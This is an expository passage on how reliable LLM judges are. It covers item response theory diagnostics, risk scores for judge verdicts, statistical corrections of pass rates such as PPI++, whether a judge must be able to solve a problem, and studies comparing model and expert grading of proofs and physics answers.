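The theory comes from exam design. It assumes that each pupil has a hidden ability, and that each question has a difficulty and separates strong pupils from weak ones more or less sharply. A program estimates all of these from the pattern of answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the texts to be graded in the place of the pupils and four versions of the judge's prompt in the place of the questions. The versions were the original, one with typos, one with extra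 line breaks and one with synonyms. For each version:

chance of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

Here *a* is how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. If *a* is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 1, a text of quality 1 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4, and a text of quality 2 has an 88% chance.

The first stage of the test needs no human grades. The spread of quality that each score covers must vary by at most 10% across different wordings of the prompt, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality must be real rather than estimation noise. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025 on summaries, dialogue, chat replies and images, and none met both standards in every case. GPT-4o, for example, passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on their coherence, where the variation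 across wordings was 29%.

The second stage compares the hidden quality, estimated from the judges' scores, with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, the estimate rose with the human scores but at a different rate, so the judges seemed to be measuring the same thing on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimate levelled off or fell as human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were responding to something else.

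The hidden "quality" in the first stage is whatever the judge responds to consistently. A judge that always rewarded length would pass that stage, so the comparison with people is still necessary.

### Which verdicts need an expert

None of this shows which verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to identify the wrong verdicts without expert labels. They used panels of 5 to 17 judges on five test sets, where the majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

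Their method gives each verdict a risk score based on up to three warning signs. The first is a panel whose overall preference is close to evenly split. Another is a judge whose confidence is hard to predict from the other judges' answers. The last is a verdict that would probably change if the two answers swapped places or the rubric were worded differently. The method ranks each sign against other items, so that 0.9 means "more worrying than 90% of them", and combines the ranks:

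risk = 1 − ((1 − split) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity))^(1/3)

An item with ranks of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 gets a risk of 0.79, the average of the three. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chat replies, every judge chose the reply that the human had rejected. This verdict got a risk of 0.97 because it was unusually sensitive to the conditions of the test, although counting the judges' votes would have made it the safest kind of verdict.

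Accepting only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores cut the error rate from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena and from 23% to 6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The score was only slightly better than simpler measures at detecting wrong verdicts, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.67 for a measure of the panel's uncertainty alone. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, 24% of the verdicts in the lowest-risk half were still wrong. The score is therefore useful for deciding which cases experts should see first, but it will not flag errors that the judges share and make confidently.

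### Correcting the pass rate

An expert-labelled sample can correct a judge's average pass rate even where it can't correct individual verdicts. The simplest method is the error-rate formula given earlier, which subtracts the leniency rate from the pass rate and divides the result by (1 − harshness − leniency). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. For the 100 explanations, the divisor was 0.21, which multiplies any sampling error in the pass rate by about 4.8. If the leniency rate were 38% instead of 75%, the divisor would be 0.58 and the error would be multiplied by only 1.7.

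The two error rates also come from a sample, and their uncertainty grows in the same way. If experts have to label a sample anyway, why not just report the share of explanations they found sound?

There is a second family of methods, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate the two error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average gap between the experts' and the judge's verdicts on the labelled sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's evidence a weight:

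true rate = experts' rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose experts find 70% of their sample sound, and the judge passes 91% of that sample but only 89% of the large set. The sample was probably a little better than average, so PPI++ lowers the experts' figure by the two-point gap multiplied by a weight. A weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 69%. The weight depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts'. If they don't predict them at all, the weight falls to zero and the estimate stays at 70%.

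The table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, from the standard formulas, assuming experts label 200 randomly chosen explanations and the judge grades an unlimited number. The last row uses Claude Fable 5's error rates from the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

| Judge | Experts alone | Error-rate formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harshness 4%, leniency 75% | ±6.5 | ±19 | ±6.1 |
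| Harshness 4%, leniency 38% | ±6.5 | ±7.6 | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (4%, 27%) | ±6.9 | ±6.7 | ±4.8 |

With the first judge, the error-rate formula is much worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. That reduction is about 10% for the first judge, 42% for the second and 52% for Claude Fable 5. The error-rate formula saves labels only if the squared correlation is above one half. When half the explanations are sound and the two error rates are equal, both rates have to be below about 15% for the formula to save labels.

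Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none was accurate enough for the error-rate formula to beat using experts alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test of chat replies.

Unlike basic prediction-powered inference, the error-rate formula can still work when the share of sound explanations changes. In the earlier example, 50% of the second solver's explanations were sound, and its pass rate was 85.5%. With error rates learned from the first solver, the formula gives the correct share, (0.855 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 50%. Basic prediction-powered inference would subtract the first solver's gap of 21.3 points and give 64.2%. It therefore needs new expert labels for each solver, whereas the error-rate formula can in principle reuse the old ones.

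### When the correction fails

Reusing the error rates is safe only if they are the same for both solvers. Suppose a new solver also has 68% sound explanations, but its unsound ones are more plausible, so the judge passes 90% of them instead of 75%. The pass rate is then 94.1%, and the formula with the old error rates estimates that (0.941 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 91% of the explanations are sound, instead of 68%.

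*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* contains a real case. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma. The divisor in the formula (1 − harshness − leniency) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. These were the results for Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
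|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction made a wrong result worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ identified the right winner, but its interval also did not contain the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear lead, even though the judge's accuracy on the two models did not differ detectably. Anyone who compares solvers should therefore have experts label some explanations from each, and should still distrust a small lead.

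How the labelled explanations are chosen also matters. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a fixed sampling scheme, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, but newer ones can handle samples that depend on earlier results. If a team sends its experts only the cases with a high risk score and treats them as a random sample, the estimated error rates will be wrong for the other cases.

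All these methods also treat the experts' labels as correct, so they reproduce any mistakes the experts make. They correct only the overall rate, not the individual verdicts. In the example of 100 explanations, the corrected rate of 68% implies that about 24 of the 89 passed explanations are unsound, but someone would still have to check the 89 to find them.

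## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

People disagree about whether an LLM judge can grade work it could not have produced. Some think it can, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes this about language models in its theory. If the assumption holds, a cheap model can grade a much stronger one. Others think a judge that can't solve a problem can't tell a right solution from a wrong one that reads well, so it ends up grading tone, layout and vocabulary. Such a judge would be least reliable on the hardest problems, where human graders are also scarce.

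### What makes something easier to check

Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but anyone can check a completed one by going through its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* appeals to that belief.

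The appeal to P and NP gives little support when the solution is written in prose. P and NP concern how computing time grows with the size of a problem for a checker that makes no mistakes, whereas a language model makes many. The solution must also contain everything the checker needs. If a proof says "it clearly follows that" and skips a step, the judge has to supply the missing argument, which can be as hard as solving the original problem. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are reliable, inexpensive to run and hard to fool exist only for formal material, such as executable programs, the rules of games and proofs written for a proof-checking program.

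A judge can still check a prose argument one step at a time. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends its answer and another checks each step against what came before. Even with the argument split into steps, the checker's verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The paper attributes this to missing knowledge of the subject.

Facts can also be easier to check than to supply, since recognising a name is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to recognise it better when training moved on to other material. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on share prices and basketball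 scores from years with less coverage. So a judge may well spot a false premise in an explanation even if it couldn't have supplied the true one.

However, when Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to producing the new answer but still tended to accept the old one. A judge with this weakness in recognition could pass a medical explanation that relies on a withdrawn guideline.

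Checking a solution is easier for a judge that has a reference answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model too weak to solve a problem from the Putnam, a hard American university competition, can still compare a solution with a reference, because it doesn't have to find the solution itself. For a prose explanation, the reference mainly lets the judge check the conclusion. The reasoning may differ from the reference, in which case the judge has to assess it on its own merits. A marking scheme can replace only some of the competence this requires.

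Some subjects offer more of these advantages than others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a judge could improve a solver that keeps trying until the judge accepts:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's ordinary accuracy

The gains were consistently higher on a group of mathematical and logical tasks than on the others.

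### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when a judge doesn't know the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times, and failed a response if any part of it was wrong. The researchers then dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

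Five of the six models also served as judges. They had already answered the same questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's solution as reference |
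|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

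Most of the trouble with grading came from not having the right answer. The expert's solution raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions and responses. The first column of figures alone would not establish this, because the questions a judge gets wrong are harder, and responses to hard questions may be harder to grade for some other reason.

The reference solution has to be correct, but who wrote it matters much less. Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference across all five judges, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa for grading single responses was 0.69 with the experts' solutions and 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that the experts had approved. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with an expert's solution edited to give a wrong answer. Judges occasionally rejected such a reference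 as wrong, but they generally graded worse with a wrong reference than with none.

This supports the second view's claim about ignorance, but it doesn't show that the judges fell back on appearance. Some of the low agreement comes from ties, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

Answering a question correctly also didn't guarantee good judgments of responses to it. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly.

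### Problems the judge can solve but still misjudges

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, gave that failure a name and a measure. The solve-to-judge gap is the chance that a judge gets its verdict wrong on a problem that it solved correctly:

gap = P(wrong verdict | correct solution)

They tested twelve judges on pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, to questions from MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Random guessing would pick the right response 50% of the time. The table shows averages for four of the judges, in per cent. RM-R1 is a model trained specifically for judging.

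| Judge | Problems solved | Verdicts right | Verdicts right, given the true answer | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 94.5 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 16.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | 80.8 | 81.6 | 96.5 | 13.9 |

Judging accuracy rises with solving accuracy. When given the true answer, the six larger judges reached 93% to 97% accuracy, regardless of how well they could solve the problems without it. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that solving ability is the main limit on judging accuracy. But their six smaller judges reached only 83% to 92% when given the answer, so even comparing a response with a known answer takes some skill.

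In one of their examples, a model misjudges a solution to a problem it had solved. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got this right when solving the problem on its own. It then judged two responses, one with this solution and another that found f(2·4) = 2 but halved the 4 and gave the point as (2, 2). It preferred the second response and praised it for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates". The model had the knowledge to reject that step but apparently didn't use it.

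Sun and colleagues' remedy is to reward a model for solving and judging in the same piece of work. The model first writes its own solution and then gives its verdict on the two responses. In training by reinforcement learning, it earns:

reward = 0.5 if its own solution is right + 0.5 if its verdict is right

For tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer, a separate reward model scores the judge's own text and the two responses. The judge's text earns the 0.5 points if its score is closer to the better response's score than to the worse one's. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, the judge can earn points only for its verdict.

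Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 pairs cut its gap from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict cut it to 30.4%. Rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5% and lowered overall judging accuracy on that benchmark from 56.7% to 53.4%. Training a model only to solve problems can therefore make it a worse judge. The comparison with the untrained model somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since only the new prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem first.

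### Whether solving an item helps in judging that item

A model that solves more problems may be better at everything, including judging. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, therefore compared solving and judging on individual questions. Eleven judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions from 21 tasks and then graded three weaker models' answers to the same questions. The judges saw one answer at a time and marked it correct or incorrect.

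F1 scores can make the link between solving a problem and judging answers to it look stronger than it is. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest. But F1 here treats correct answers as the positive class, and the weaker models were mostly right on the questions that Llama could answer. The judges on MMLU-Pro also marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers as correct than actually were, an error that does little harm to F1 where most answers are correct.

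Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation, which measures how closely solving and judging are related when the correctness of the graded answer is held fixed. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 judge-dataset pairs they report and never reached 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong, and Sun and colleagues' figures help to show why. They don't report how often their judges were right on problems they couldn't solve, but it follows from the other numbers, assuming that all of these cover the same problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 81.6% of its MMLU-Pro questions, gave the right verdict on 83.2% of those, and was right on 78.9% of all questions:

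accuracy on unsolved problems = (0.789 − 0.816 × 0.832) / 0.184 = 0.60

The judge was right 83% of the time on questions it could solve and 60% of the time on the others. This 23-point difference corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22, which is within the range of 0.13 to 0.29 that Lin and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. The two papers therefore describe much the same relationship. It looks weak as a correlation because judges get many verdicts right without solving the question and many wrong after solving it.

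The same calculation gives very different results for the other two subjects. On GPQA, the judge was right on 76% of the questions it could solve and about 42% of those it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. On MATH, the figures were 93% and 94%. The 94% is a rough estimate because it comes from fewer than a tenth of the problems, but it fits the idea that a judge can follow written mathematics it failed to produce.

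Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own answer as a reference, which raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. This mostly ties the verdict to the judge's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it improved judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Similarly, GPT-4o's own answers helped it on questions it got right and misled it on the rest.

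### Explanations that the judge could not write

In most of these experiments, the judge decides whether an answer is right. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) had models grade short explanations of data. They generated 500 artificial time series, each with a question such as whether the values contain a sudden spike. For every series, a program wrote one correct explanation, one with figures up to 15% off, and one that was wrong, for instance because it denied the spike. Six models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the program's three, and graded single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Guessing would score about 0.33 on each of the last two tasks.

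Averaged over all question types, the models wrote correct explanations 13% to 38% of the time. They picked the best explanation in 41% to 84% of cases and graded single ones correctly in 29% to 72%. The averages hide some striking differences:

| Model | Question about | Writing | Picking the best of three | Grading one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | a drop in a seasonal pattern | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
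| DeepSeek V3.2 | a change in the average | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | a change in the average | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 8B | a spike | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | a spike | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | a spike | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The top three rows are good evidence that a judge can grade explanations it couldn't write. The 0.96 is weaker evidence of this, because Qwen could also write those explanations. In the last two rows, the models nearly always described a spike correctly but often failed to pick the correct description. Sivalingam and colleagues' own results for spikes therefore contradict their conclusion that grading is consistently more reliable than writing.

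Many judges did well here but very badly on the finance questions, where they had to know the accounting rule. Here, the prompt contained the whole series and a grading rubric, so the judge needed no outside knowledge. The explanation also shows the judge where to look. Given the claim that the value rises by 452% at step 35, the judge can compare two numbers, while a writer has to find step 35 first, much as in the Sudoku case.

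The design also made grading easier in less interesting ways. The program wrote the incorrect explanations in wordy, hedged language, so a judge could have rejected some of them for their style. A human grader could also fail a model's own explanation for leaving out figures that the program's correct version always contained. In one failed example, Qwen's explanation correctly described a series as becoming less variable, but it put the change at step 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations.

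### Omissions

The judges in all these tests were given something to accept or reject, but to assess completeness, a judge has to notice what is missing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5 models scored an F1 of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on size, when asked about one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when asked to list all the words that fit. World knowledge can't explain the difference, because the rule and the words were the same in both tasks.

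Reviewing a finished list didn't solve the problem. Models were much better at noticing when Chen and colleagues had added a wrong item than when they had removed a correct one. The detection rates, minus the rate of false alarms on perfect lists, were 30% for added items and 9% for removed ones, and the second rate isn't clearly above zero.

These models answered without written reasoning. Letting GPT-5.1 reason reduced the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01 on the word task, but reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for computer programs. Neither the rule in that task nor the standard for a complete medical or legal explanation is a short phrase that a model can apply to one item after another. A judge may agree that a blood clot in the lung could explain a patient's symptoms, yet not notice that a doctor's list of possible causes omits it. Judges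 that write their own answer keys have the same weakness, so a solver could lose marks for a valid answer that is missing from the key.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A judge can assess an explanation without being able to solve the problem if the prompt contains a correct solution, if the explanation points to evidence that the judge can check, or if the judge recognises a fact that it couldn't recall. Where none of these applied, as with the finance questions and GPQA, judges that couldn't answer the question did little better than chance.

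Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge it reliably either. Even the best judge in Sun and colleagues' tests misjudged 14% of the problems it had solved. Reliability also depends on which model wrote the solution. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, and Lu and colleagues found that judges that were better at solving problems were more likely to pass wrong solutions from their own model family.

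Being able to solve the problem helps a judge assess whole explanations even less than these figures suggest, because in most of the tests a verdict counts as correct if it picks the right final answer. A judge that solves the problem and then only compares answers would pass a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps, like the one to the geometry problem discussed earlier. To catch such errors, the judge must also check the steps, and a high score on solving the problems doesn't show that it can.

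## Judges and experts on proofs and physics solutions

Proofs are a good test of whether a judge can check steps. The problem usually states the conclusion ("prove that..."), so a judge can't grade the proof by comparing a final answer with a key. Experts can usually tell whether a step is valid, and a single false step can invalidate the whole proof.

Suppose a proof reads well and is correct except for one plausible but invalid step, which concludes that a function f is continuous because a sequence of continuous functions gets closer and closer to f at every point. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. Below 1 the powers shrink towards 0, but at 1 they always equal 1, so their limit jumps from 0 to 1 and is not continuous. The step would be valid if the convergence were uniform, meaning roughly that the functions approach f at a common rate everywhere.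 No mathematician who knows this counterexample would defend the step.

### University-level proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, give this confusion about convergence as an example of a small but fatal gap in an otherwise plausible proof. They had five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, write proofs for 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems in ten fields. They reworded the problems to make models less likely to recognise them.

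Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the over 1,300 resulting proofs. All the experts had at least taken doctoral-level courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof passed with a score of 0.9 or more, which allowed for minor gaps in the writing. Experts gave full credit to valid proofs that used a different approach from the reference solution.

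Seven LLM judges then graded the proofs with a rubric that the experts had refined for each problem. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows results for three of the judges. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the leniency rates and DeepSeek's harshness rate, and the other figures were calculated from these.

| Judge | Pass rate | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
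|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. Of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 flawed ones and failed about 8 sound ones. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes, passing about 12 flawed proofs and failing about 6 sound ones, though its pass rate was further from the experts'. About one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

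GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average, nearly as much as the difference between 0.75, the usual score for a proof with a fatal gap, and 0.9, which is a pass. The judges were also lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked only for a pass or a fail, so the six-point scale doesn't explain the leniency.

The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, which often requires the writer to construct an object with certain properties, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 too low and Grok 4 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that omit routine steps, for example in a standard contour integral, while model judges mark them down.

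That may well be true, but a judge with the same standards in every field could produce much of the same pattern, because the share of sound proofs differs between fields. The solvers did badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems, and very well in complex analysis. Suppose a judge passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails 9% of sound ones in every field. Where 40% of the proofs are sound, it would pass 59%, which is 19 points too many. Where 95% are sound, it would pass 88%, which is 7 points too few. It would seem generous in the first field and harsh in the second. To show that judges apply different standards, researchers would have to compare the leniency and harshness rates field by field.

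### Did the judges ignore a stricter rubric?

The rubric in the main test let writers skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. Gonzalez and colleagues also had the judges grade with a stricter, course-specific rubric, which deducts marks for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second, and the mean absolute error rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the model largely applies its own standard for a correct proof instead of following its instructions.

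This is weak evidence, because the experts graded only under the first rubric, so the correct scores under the stricter one are unknown. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would have changed few scores if few proofs used an advanced theorem. If most proofs did, it might have lowered their scores by similar amounts, which would leave the correlation almost unchanged.

The experts' behaviour makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a solver used an advanced theorem to avoid the main argument, although their rubric didn't tell them to. A judge that followed the stricter rubric might therefore have moved closer to the experts' scores.

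The judges' average scores fell somewhat under the new rule, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Whether those drops are too small depends on how many proofs broke the rule. A better test would have experts grade a sample under both rubrics and check whether the judge lowered its scores on the same proofs as the experts did.

### Competition proofs

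Judges seem to do much better on competition problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thirteen graders, who had all competed at the Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave reasons. They had the official solution where one was available and could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

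After several hundred proofs, the graders also received a list of possible errors in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, but not the model's verdict. Their rate of agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly after this, so there was no clear sign that the lists pulled them towards the model's opinion.

Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, as in the earlier example of two experts, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. So the experts mostly shared a standard for what counts as a correct proof.

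Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct, so a judge that marked every proof incorrect would have been right 64% of the time. The table shows how often six of the judges matched the human verdict.

| Judge | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
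| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Dekoninck and colleagues call the best judges human-level, and GPT-5 did agree with the graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. A judge that made no mistakes would have matched about 95% of the human verdicts, so GPT-5 could still improve. With only 292 proofs, the margin of error on its score is about 3.5 points either way.

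These results don't give separate error rates, but they do put an upper limit on GPT-5's leniency rate. It was wrong on 10.7% of the proofs, and 64% of the proofs were flawed. If all its mistakes were flawed proofs that it passed, the rate would be 10.7 / 64, or 17%. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, had a leniency rate of 38% on the university problems. The difference probably comes mostly from the material, since many of the flawed university proofs had only a subtle gap. A developer can't assume that a judge that does well on olympiad proofs will do equally well on proofs from a graduate course.

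Giving the judges an official solution hardly helped. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. An expert's solution helped far more on the finance questions discussed earlier. This is probably because it supplied the answer, while a proof problem usually states the answer already.

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were each least accurate when judging their own proofs, though Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. A model that checks its own proof may repeat the misunderstanding that led to an error in it.

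A judge that can't certify proofs may still be useful for choosing between them. In one experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then picked one. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Grading the eight separately and picking one with a good grade raised this to 36%. Comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%, though this still left more than half of the chosen proofs wrong.

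### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the error

A verdict of "incorrect" doesn't help a student or a referee much unless the judge also identifies the error. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026) compared the kinds of error that experts and a judge named in proofs about graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Five models each tried to prove 11 graduate-level results. Three experts who had taught and graded graduate mathematics marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them. The judge, GPT-4o, also had an expert's reference solution.

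When the solvers received only the question, the average kappa was 0.68 between two experts and 0.50 between an expert and the judge. When the prompt told the solvers to reason step by step, the averages were 0.61 between two experts and 0.57 between an expert and the judge. With only 55 proofs in each condition, these differences are rather uncertain.

Both the experts and the judge, GPT-4o, sorted errors into types, such as an invented or misstated theorem, a mistake in carrying out the right method, an unsuitable method, or an incomplete argument. On a problem about cycles of even length, two experts found that four of the models had invented or misstated a theorem, while GPT-4o described the main problem as an unsuitable method. On a problem about long paths, the experts mostly found mistakes in carrying out the right method, while GPT-4o mostly reported incomplete arguments.

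These differences would matter to a student repairing a proof. Someone who has misquoted a theorem needs to look it up, and may waste hours if a judge tells them to find a different approach. But the types overlap, and an argument that skips a case could reasonably count as either incomplete or badly carried out, so some of the disagreement may be about labels.

Long proofs were also hard to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 7,611 words when the prompt told it to reason step by step, compared with 310 for GPT-5. GPT-4o passed none of these long proofs, while the experts passed 18% on average. The experts struggled to pick out the main argument, so even their verdicts are somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how newer judges would handle such proofs.

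### When the physics answer key is wrong

In most physics tests, the grader only compares a final answer with a key. That should be easier than checking a proof, but it fails if the key is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-grade answers from six widely used benchmarks in September 2026. They sorted the errors into three groups: a faulty question or answer key, a grader that rejected a correct answer, and a real mistake by the solver.

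Of 308 errors, 194 came from the question or answer key, 95 from the grader and 19 from the solver. The table shows these counts for each benchmark and the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Original grader | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Solver error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | LLM judge | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
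| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Rules and LLM judge | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | LLM judge | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | Official evaluator | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

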